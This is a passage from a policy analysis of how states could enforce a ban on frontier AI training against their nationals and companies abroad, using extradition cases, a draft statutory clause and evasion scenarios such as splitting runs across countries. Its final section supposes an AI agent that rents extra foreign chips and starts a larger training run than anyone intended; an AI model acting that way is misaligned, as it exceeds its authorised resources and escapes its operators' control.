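Saudi Arabia detained Emms in February 2022, first in prison and then on bail, after the FBI obtained an Interpol red notice, according to The Record's *US fails in bid to extradite Brit for helping North Korea*. A red notice is a request to police worldwide to locate and provisionally arrest someone, but each state decides how to respond. In an interview reposted by the campaign group Detained in Dubai, Emms maintained that the United States had no grounds to pursue him for what he did in North Korea. After about eight months,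 Saudi Arabia rejected the extradition request and he left for Russia. Moscow police later arrested him on the same notice, according to CryptoSlate's *British citizen who helped North Korea evade US sanctions via crypto arrested*. But CoinGeek reports that he told a reporter Russia had let him stay while he sought asylum.

The foreigners in an unlicensed AI laboratory would probably be at least as hard to extradite. The engineer's home state might convict its own citizen but never get custody of the managers who recruited the engineer and paid for the work.

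### The pilot and the arms-export rules

American arms-export law covers teaching as well as weapons. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations require approval for a "defense service," which includes training foreign forces and helping foreigners use military equipment, whether in the United States or abroad. An American instructor in South Africa would therefore need approval to train a Chinese military pilot there, and the department's policy is to refuse such approvals for China.

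Unlike the North Korea sanctions, these rules may require a U.S. person to get approval for a defence service even if everything they teach is already public. That approach would suit frontier training, because a senior engineer is often valuable for knowing which published methods to combine and what to do when a run starts to fail. It would also be open to a stronger free-speech challenge than the one Griffith made.

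Duggan flew for the US Marines, moved to Australia in 2002 and ran a leisure-flight company called Top Gun Tasmania. He moved to China in 2013. A US grand jury indicted him in 2017, and prosecutors unsealed the indictment after his arrest. It alleges that between November 2009 and November 2012 he helped train Chinese military pilots in South Africa without the necessary approval, including in how to fly from an aircraft carrier. According to Armed Forces Press' *Australian court upholds extradition of former US Marine to face charges* (2026), he worked at the Test Flying Academy of South Africa.

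Duggan is charged with two counts of violating the Arms Export Control Act and one of conspiring to launder money, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. A fourth count, of conspiring to violate the same Act and defraud the United States, carries up to five. According to WTOP, Duggan has called the allegations political posturing and says the United States has unfairly singled him out. No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The Australian courts have considered only whether the government may extradite him to the United States.

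The indictment had little effect on Duggan while he lived in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. Australian police arrested him in October 2022, soon after he returned, and he has been in custody since. His case shows how slow extradition can be even between close allies. A magistrate found him eligible for surrender in May 2024, and the attorney-general ordered it that December. The Federal Court dismissed his challenge in April 2026.

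On 4 December 2026 officers took Duggan from prison to Sydney airport, but a new legal action stopped the handover. Justice Michael Wigney barred the attorney-general from surrendering him before 5 p.m. on 11 December, when the court is due to consider the case again. Duggan's lawyers argue that the surrender is no longer valid because Australia did not remove him within the 60 days its law allows, according to Noovo Info's *L’Australie bloque l’extradition d’un ancien Marine vers les États-Unis* (2026).

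### When the conduct must be a crime in both states

Duggan's main argument in April was that the extradition treaty required dual criminality, meaning that the conduct had to be a crime in both countries when it took place. The United States had relied on Australian offences that took effect only in 2018, years after the alleged training.

Stellios (2026), the judge in *Duggan v Attorney General of Australia*, disagreed. The treaty requires an offence to be punishable in both countries but does not specify when. Under Australia's Extradition Act, the test is whether the conduct would have been an offence in Australia when the extradition request arrived, which for Duggan was December 2022. The attorney-general had not argued that older Australian offences covered the conduct, so Stellios did not decide whether it had been lawful in Australia when it took place.

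This reading would matter to an engineer who moved to a non-member state. For example, the engineer's home state might ban unlicensed training in 2027, the engineer might join a run abroad in 2028, and the host state might adopt the same ban in 2030. Under a rule like Australia's, the host state could then surrender the engineer for work that it had allowed in 2028. The engineer could fairly object that they had relied on the host state's law. The home state would answer that its own ban already applied to the engineer and that extradition does not create a new offence. Other countries may require the work to have been a crime under their own law when it was done, as the House of Lords did in 1999 when it considered whether Britain could extradite the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet.

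Three of the four alleged offences happened entirely outside the United States, which raised a separate difficulty. The treaty requires extradition for such an offence if the state holding the suspect would also punish it outside its own territory, and otherwise leaves the choice to that state's government. Australia's equivalent offences covered its citizens abroad, so the condition was met. A member state whose training ban applied only within its borders would have no comparable duty to extradite an American who had trained a model in a third country, even if it and the United States had both banned the training. This is another reason for an AI treaty to require every member to cover its nationals abroad.

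### Giving up citizenship

Duggan renounced his American citizenship in 2016, according to Armed Forces Press. That was about four years after the last alleged offence, and renunciation does not cancel liability for what a person did as a citizen. The date he lost citizenship could still be contested, because American law can treat someone as having lost it on the day they became a citizen of another country, if they meant to give up their American nationality by doing so. Duggan became an Australian citizen in January 2012. A court that used that date might find that he was no longer a U.S. person for the last ten months of the alleged period, but most of the period would be unaffected.

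A training ban based on nationality would work the same way. An engineer who renounced citizenship after the training run would remain liable, and one who changed nationality halfway through could still face a charge for the months before the change.

Renouncing citizenship is hard for most people. They lose the right to live in their home country, and they normally need a second nationality first to avoid becoming stateless. But a government that wanted a particular engineer could offer citizenship along with the job. The engineer could then renounce their original citizenship to get outside the ban, and might also be protected from extradition for earlier work, since many states do not extradite their own citizens.

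A home state could respond by basing the duty on a person's past job instead of their citizenship. Australia passed a law in 2024 that requires many former defence staff to get permission before they work for a foreign military or government. A similar restriction could cover people who had led the largest training runs, for a fixed number of years after they left the job. Its legal basis would be weaker once they had given up their citizenship, and a host state would probably not enforce it, but they would still risk arrest if they visited their former country.

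### A host state with no matching crime

Spain and Australia are US allies with extradition treaties, yet American prosecutors had difficulties in both. A non-member state would usually have a simpler reason to refuse extradition, because its own law would permit frontier training and the dual criminality requirement would not be met. A government that had issued the laboratory's permit would also be going back on its own decision if it surrendered the staff.

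Prosecutors can sometimes seek extradition on another charge. Courts generally compare the conduct rather than the names of the offences, and most countries punish theft of trade secrets, fraud and money laundering. An engineer who copied a former employer's code before leaving might therefore be extraditable for the theft. But extradition treaties normally let the home state try a person only for the offences for which they were extradited, so it might have to accept a conviction for theft and drop the charge of unlicensed training.

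Spain's National Court divided an indictment in this way. According to Particle.news' *Spain's National Court Confirms Extradition of Ex-UNOPS Executive to the US*, it approved extraditing Vitaly Vanshelboim, a former United Nations official, on charges of bribery, fraud and money laundering, but refused three conspiracy counts because Spanish law had no equivalent offence. Conspiracy was the only charge against Griffith, and it would be a natural charge against a team planning a training run.

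A host state can also refuse extradition because its own law protects the conduct. Spain refused to extradite Oswaldo Eustáquio to Brazil partly because Spanish law protected the speech for which Brazil wanted him, according to Particle.news' *Spain Definitively Rejects Brazil’s Extradition Bid for Oswaldo Eustáquio*. An engineer accused only of publishing training methods could make the same argument.

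### Pressure on someone who stays away

If extradition fails, the home state can wait for the engineer to travel. Italian police arrested van Anraat in Milan, and an engineer who visits family at home or travels to conferences would run a similar risk. But an engineer who has read about Griffith may stop travelling.

The state can also revoke the engineer's passport. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court let the government do this to Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents from abroad. Revocation makes travel difficult but gives the home state no power to bring the person back, and it can make them more dependent on the host country. After the United States revoked former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden's passport in 2013, he spent more than a month in a Moscow airport before Russia granted him asylum.

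Freezing assets puts pressure on someone who still has money within the government's reach. American courts can take property connected with certain crimes without first convicting the owner, and a federal statute lets them bar a fugitive who refuses to return from contesting the seizure. A foreign laboratory could reduce this pressure by replacing what the engineer lost and paying the engineer through a local bank.

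Any prosecution also needs evidence. Griffith supplied much of it himself by giving the FBI his phone, and the Ho case involved emails and payments in the United States. Proof of an engineer's part in a foreign training run would mostly be on the laboratory's servers. States can request such records under mutual legal assistance treaties, but many of those treaties let the host state refuse a search if the conduct is not a crime there. Prosecutors might do better with a colleague who had returned home and was willing to testify.

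Some states could try the engineer in absentia. France, Italy and the Netherlands allow this under certain conditions, although European human rights law generally entitles people to a new trial if they did not know about the first and had not tried to evade it. American federal courts cannot begin a criminal trial in the defendant's absence. A conviction in absentia could support the seizure of property and arrest warrants in other member states, but a host state that had refused extradition before the verdict would have little reason to grant it afterwards.

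### The right to leave

Critics could object that such a ban makes emigration pointless for people whose only valuable skill is training large models. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, but allows states to limit that right by law where necessary to protect national security, public order or the rights of others.

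A ban on taking part in frontier training does not itself stop anyone from leaving the country. An engineer can still emigrate, work on smaller models and criticise the ban from abroad, so it restricts only one kind of work. That argument is weaker if the law also restricts advice or covers models far below the frontier, because it might then leave an AI researcher with little work they could lawfully do.

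Exit bans and passport revocation are harder to defend. In 1999 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said that preventing people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets, for example, would fail its test for restrictions. A government that kept every experienced AI engineer at home because of what they knew would be doing much the same. It would have a better case for stopping a particular engineer if it had evidence that the engineer planned to join an unlicensed run, and if a court could review the decision promptly. If it revoked the passport of someone already abroad, it should still offer a travel document to return home, since the Covenant also protects the right to enter one's own country.

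## A frontier-training ban applied to five situations abroad

A legislature could build most of a ban on frontier training abroad from the precedents. A short version, added to a member state's ordinary ban at home, might read:

1. No covered person may knowingly do frontier training, or take part in it, anywhere in the world, except for the licensed developer.
2. A covered person is a national of this state or a company organised under its law.
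3. A covered person that controls a foreign entity must take all reasonable steps to prevent it from doing frontier training.
4. A permit from another state is not a defence.

Frontier training here means training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and control means holding more than half the votes or board seats. The clause includes the words "anywhere in the world" to rebut the presumption against extraterritoriality, which defeated the prosecution in *Mitchell*. The parent's duty comes from the Treasury's investment rule. Because the clause is so short, it leaves gaps, most of which appear when it is applied to particular people and companies.

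### An engineer employed by a foreign laboratory

An American engineer moves to a non-member state, joins a local laboratory and writes the code that spreads a training run over thousands of chips. The clause covers the engineer but not the employer. *Blackmer* supports the home state's power to bind the engineer. The 1998 amendment to the FCPA is the best model for the wording, because a ban worded that way would apply even if the engineer never contacted anyone at home. Without a treaty, an American court might still doubt Congress's power if the laboratory belonged to a foreign government and sold nothing.

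Prosecutors would find it hardest to prove what the engineer knew. Large laboratories divide up the work, and someone who maintains the software that feeds data to the chips may never learn how big the run will be. The employer might also reuse the code in a larger run after the engineer has left. The word "knowingly" rightly protects such people, but it also gives laboratories a reason to keep their staff ignorant. The FCPA's "high probability" test of knowledge would help prevent this.

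The clause should also cover anyone who joins work on a run designed to exceed 10^25 FLOP, whether or not it ever does. If the offence began only when the total passed that threshold, the authorities could not act until the model was nearly finished.

None of this would bring the engineer home, because the host state permits the work and would normally refuse extradition. The legislature could add a defence for people who resign and report the training run within 30 days of learning its size. This would give prosecutors witnesses, which they would need more than a longer maximum sentence.

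### A subsidiary with its own cluster

Suppose instead that an American laboratory's wholly owned subsidiary in a non-member state trains a model on a local cluster with local staff. The clause binds the parent and any Americans on the subsidiary's staff but, by design, not the subsidiary itself. The *Sensor* court refused to let the United States treat a Dutch company as American because of its owner, and a host state's court would probably do the same for an AI company.

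The legislature could make the parent company liable to a fine even if it took every reasonable step and failed to stop the run, as the Iran sanctions rule does. Liability without fault is fair enough for a fine but not for a prison sentence.

A host government could also order the run to continue, or a court could put the subsidiary under an administrator, as in the Fruehauf case. The clause should therefore require the parent to put controls on chip use and code access in place before a large cluster comes into use, and should require the parent's approval for any job above a tenth of the threshold. A parent that had already handed over complete copies of its code and weights could do little except fire people.

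### A 30 per cent stake

A company that holds 30 per cent of a foreign laboratory does not control it under the clause, so it has no duty to prevent the laboratory's training. But if the company supplies unpublished weights or methods for a training run, it takes part in that run. Section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act, which bans indirect participation, supports treating such supply as participation.

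If the company supplied nothing and only kept its shares, the clause would not apply. The FCPA's accounting rules could be a model for this case, since they require an issuer with half the votes or fewer to use its influence in good faith. A ban could require any covered company with a stake of at least 20 per cent to vote against frontier training and provide no new money for it. Forcing the company to sell would probably be a mistake, because the buyer might want the training to go ahead.

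Transferring weights raises a further problem because the recipient can build on training already done. Suppose the company lawfully trains a model at home with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and sends the weights to the foreign laboratory, which trains the model with another 5 × 10^24. Neither stage passes the threshold, but the total is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The clause should therefore count the computation already spent on the starting model.

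If the clause always counted earlier training, however, a student who slightly adjusted a published model could commit a crime because someone else had trained the original with 10^26 FLOP. The clause could avoid this by counting earlier training only if the developers were working together or the weights were unpublished. Published models would then need a separate limit on further training, as in MIRI's draft treaty.

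### Staff at home and chips abroad

In the fourth situation, a laboratory's staff in Boston write the code, start the run and correct it when it goes wrong, while the chips are in a non-member state. This is the easiest case for the home state, because its jurisdiction over its own territory covers foreign employees as well as citizens. It can arrest the staff and seize their laptops, emails and pay records. Under a 2018 statute, an American warrant can also require a provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data it stores abroad, though that would not help with records held only by a local data centre.

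The main risk is that if a domestic ban punishes only "training", a court following *Abitron* might decide that training happens where the chips are. The ban should state that anyone who designs, starts, supervises or adjusts a frontier training run while in the country is doing frontier training there, wherever the chips are. An American court could then treat the case as domestic.

The laboratory could respond by moving the whole team to the host state. The ban would still bind its American employees because of their nationality, but not its foreign employees. A legislature could extend the clause to permanent residents, as US export rules do, though the home state's claim over them would weaken once they had settled elsewhere.

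### A company that leaves before it trains

The clause is weakest against people who plan ahead. A company can reincorporate in a non-member state, and its founders can take another nationality and give up their own. If training begins only after that, the clause covers neither the company nor its founders, but it still covers any nationals who remain on the staff.

The home state could deal with this by forbidding the preparations. Before they leave, the founders are still nationals and the company is still organised at home, so the home state has firm jurisdiction over them if they send weights, code or chips abroad for an unlicensed run. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office says S. 5493 would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its prohibitions, but a clause that named these transfers would be easier to apply than a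 general word like "circumvent".

A successor rule would go further by treating a foreign company as a national one for a set period, such as three years, if it had taken over most of a national company's staff or technology. American tax law has a similar rule in section 7874 of the Internal Revenue Code. A foreign company that acquires an American one can count as American if the American company's former shareholders own at least 80 per cent of the acquirer and the group does little business in the country where the acquirer is incorporated. The *Barcelona Traction* exception for evasion gives such a rule some support in international law, but a host state would be unlikely to accept it as a basis for criminal punishment.

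A state can sometimes still influence a company that has moved abroad. In April 2026 China blocked the American company Meta from buying the AI start-up Manus. *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (ABC News, 2026) describes Manus as a Singapore company with Chinese roots. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the price was $2 billion and that China made Meta cancel the deal. China presumably had leverage over people or business that Manus still had in China. A company that had cut such ties would be harder to influence, and a government answerable to independent courts would need a statute before it could try.

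The legislature would have to include these rules from the start, because a move could be quick. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one would take twelve months. Renting an existing cluster would take less time. A new nationality usually requires years of residence, but several Caribbean states sell citizenship within months.

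### One run in four countries

A laboratory could also stay below the threshold in every country by dividing the work. If it splits a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP equally among data centres in four states, the amount in each is:

2 × 10^25 ÷ 4 = 5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is half the threshold, so a ban that counted computation separately for each country or data centre would never apply, even though training the model took twice the permitted amount in total.

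Splitting a run in this way is becoming easier. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of, for example, 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. Each site may need even fewer. An Nvidia H100 running at 40 per cent of peak speed takes about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. The four-country run would therefore need about 14 million chip-hours, or roughly 1,200 chips at each site for four months.

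The clause should define a run as all the computation used to train one model under a common plan, regardless of where it takes place, how many companies do it or how often they pause. The total should include computation used to generate the model's training data, or a laboratory could move much of the work into that stage. It should exclude abandoned experiments that contributed nothing to the finished model. The Commerce Department's rule on remote access is a partial template, though it adds up the capacity of linked data centres rather than the size of a run.

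A data centre operator may not know about the other three sites. Operators in member states could require large customers to declare the planned total in writing, so that a customer who lied would bear most of the blame. Scher and Thiergart also describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours at every site, because each of the four data centres, with a share of only 3.5 million chip-hours, could truthfully show that it had no room for a run of 7 million.

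*The Closing Window* (Barnett, MIRI, 2026) suggests limiting the memory of clusters that inspectors do not monitor, lowering their maximum size, or looking for suspicious data traffic between them. Those measures need cooperation from the states where the clusters are. In a non-member state, the home government would depend on evidence from the people who organised the run, which is another reason to define the offence by what they planned.

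### Who takes part in a run

The clause must also distinguish people who help to train a model from people who happen to work nearby. *Article VIII* of MIRI's draft treaty would forbid its parties to assist banned AI research by, among other things, "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing". If a training ban applied that list to individuals, it would make a lecturer liable as well as the person who ran the cluster. A ban on any employment that "may assist" the run, borrowed from the export rules, could cover a cleaner who knew about the project from the news.

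A narrower definition would combine a particular kind of help with knowledge of its purpose:

> To take part in a run means to design, operate, direct or finance it, or to supply it with chips, computing time, data, unpublished code, unpublished weights or technical advice, knowing that it is frontier training.

The definition would exclude cleaners, cooks, security guards and electricians who maintain the building, because they do none of these things. It would also exclude lawyers who explain the ban, and it should expressly exempt outside researchers who test an unlicensed model to warn the public.

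Cloud resellers are a harder case. A company that rents out a few dozen chips through a website cannot know what every customer does with them, and the definition would not cover it. But a reseller that rents 2,500 H100s to an AI laboratory for four months has good reason to ask how they will be used. If it avoided asking, a court could find that it was aware of a high probability that the customer was doing frontier training. Requiring resellers to obtain the customer's declaration for rentals above a fixed number of chip-hours would give honest ones a clear way to comply.

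The definition would not cover researchers who only publish papers, even if a foreign laboratory used their work, because they supply nothing unpublished. The nuclear rules similarly exempt published research. If a researcher then spent a week helping the laboratory apply a paper, that would be technical advice, which the clause would cover.

### Where leading AI researchers work

How much a ban on nationals would achieve depends on who the leading researchers are and where they work. The best-known figures are based on researchers who published at NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious AI conferences. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, give these figures for 2019 and 2022. The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* (2026) accompanies an analysis that repeated the method for 2025.

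| Conference year | Working at US institutions | Working at Chinese institutions | First degree from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% | 29% |
| 2022 | 42% | 28% | Nearly half |
| 2025 | 32% | 37% | Half |

By 2025 only 12 per cent of the authors had begun their studies in the United States. An American ban would cover nearly a third of these researchers while they worked in the country. If first degrees are a fair guide to nationality, though, the ban would bind only about 12 per cent of them as citizens wherever they went, and a Chinese ban would bind about half. If both countries joined the agreement, their bans would together bind roughly 62 per cent by nationality.

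These are rough estimates. Many people who took a first degree in China have since become American citizens, so the American share is probably too low. The Economist also cautions that Chinese academics may have stronger incentives to present at the conference, while America's leading researchers increasingly work in laboratories that publish little. It found that 15 per cent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, had a degree from a Chinese institution. Among conference authors at American institutions, about 35 per cent had a Chinese first degree, and the same share had an American one.

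Foreign researchers have left the United States less often than these numbers might suggest. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. But the ten included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, one of China's leading laboratories. All 100 also made their choice while American laboratories could offer them frontier work. Under a ban, only the licensed developer could, so more researchers might leave.

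The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89 per cent between 2017 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A non-member state could therefore increasingly recruit people who had never lived there and whom American law would not bind.

ThePrint (2026) cites a count of AI authors and inventors outside China that puts India second with 50,460, behind the United States with 220,520 and just ahead of Germany. Most of these people have probably never worked on a frontier model, but an agreement without India would leave a large pool of trained people free to join a foreign laboratory.

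None of these sources gives the number of Americans who already work for foreign AI companies. The AI Sovereignty Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in September 2025, would require the Commerce Department to study these workers and the movement of AI work abroad, and to produce a first report in 240 days, according to congress.wiki's *AI Sovereignty Act* (2025). A government planning a ban would want those figures before deciding whom to cover.

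### China's travel limits

China has begun to restrict its AI researchers before they leave the country. In May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported, citing unnamed sources, that important AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Some had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. By September the authorities also required approval for the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), citing Bloomberg, noted that this requirement was not a complete travel ban and might not apply to every family.

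These limits are mostly informal, but published border rules with a related purpose took effect on 15 September. The authorities can now stop citizens who have broken technology export rules from leaving if the breach endangers industrial or technological security. People who commit crimes abroad that harm national security can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return, according to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). ABC News reported that China's internet regulator said the rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. A Taiwanese official objected that the rules give a legal basis to practices that previously had none.

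China restricts AI researchers' travel to keep technology from the United States, not to prevent frontier training. If China joined an AI agreement, it could use the same restrictions to stop an engineer at the airport, which would be far more effective than asking a host state for extradition. If China stayed out, the restrictions would help it keep many of the world's leading researchers in a country where they could continue training frontier models.

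Other member states should be reluctant to copy the approval system. It restricts people because of what they know, much like the exit bans that the UN Human Rights Committee criticised in 1999. It may also backfire. According to InternetUA, Bloomberg concluded that ambitious specialists may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, which could be before the authorities have reason to notice them. The exit ban for people who return similarly gives an engineer who has broken the law abroad another reason not to come home.

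### Who has the chips

A host state also needs a cluster, but it does not need many chips, so the concentration of computing in the United States helps the home states less than it might seem to. Barnett writes that most AI chips are in American data centres, and Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the country, more than ten times as many as in any other. But the 7 million chip-hours in a 10^25 FLOP run amount to about 2,400 H100s working for four months. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so the run would need about one seven-thousandth of it. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, the computing would cost about $14 million.

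A run fifty times larger would need about 120,000 chips for the same period, or 0.7 per cent of world capacity. Far fewer countries could provide that many. Chip restrictions would therefore be much more effective against the largest runs than against those just over the threshold. For runs near the threshold, the home state would have to rely more on its authority over people.

Who owns and operates a foreign cluster affects who can stop a run there. JUPITER, a publicly owned European supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. If each performed like an H100, the machine could complete 10^25 operations in about twelve days. An American ban would not bind its owners. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 announced in 2025 that it would build a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Both operators are American, so the clause would cover them if they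 knowingly hosted an unlicensed run. If G42 took over operating the cluster, the United States would have to rely on export controls and on its authority over any Americans who stayed.

That position could change quickly because, as Barnett notes, the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing fast. Export controls could still slow the construction of new clusters, since Nvidia supplies over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

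### When AI agents do the research

A ban on nationals works partly because frontier training has depended on a small number of experienced people. Barnett describes how governments could track these people and regularly interview them about their work, but warns that researchers could defeat this by moving to an uncooperative state. Barnett also expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective if AI systems can automate AI research. A laboratory that lost thirty American engineers could then use AI agents, which have no nationality and can't be imprisoned, to do much of their work.

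People still have to pay for the chips, decide what to train and instruct the agents. The clause should apply to any of them who are nationals, even if an agent starts the run. Its wording should cover anyone who takes part "directly, through another person or through software". Otherwise, a defendant in Boston could argue that the agent had started the run.

The knowledge requirement would cause more trouble. Suppose the defendant told an agent to improve a model, and the agent rented more foreign chips and started a larger run than anyone had intended. The defendant might not have known that the run would pass the threshold. A legislature could deal with this by requiring anyone who lets an agent start training runs to set a fixed limit on the computation the agent can use. Failing to set the limit would be an offence, probably punished by a fine, and prosecutors would not have to prove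 what the defendant had expected the agent to do.

The company that provides the agents could also be liable. An American company that sold access to a research agent to a foreign laboratory it knew was doing frontier training would be supplying technical advice, and the clause could say so expressly. The company could then close the account, which would be much easier than extraditing an engineer. But closing the account would not stop a laboratory that had its own copy of a capable model. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

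Better research would also make a fixed threshold less useful. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 3 × 10^24 after a year on the slow estimate and less than 2 × 10^23 on the fast one, so the statute should expressly let a regulator lower the threshold. A lower threshold would cover many more people, including university researchers who had never worked at a frontier laboratory, and each of them would matter less to whether the training went ahead.
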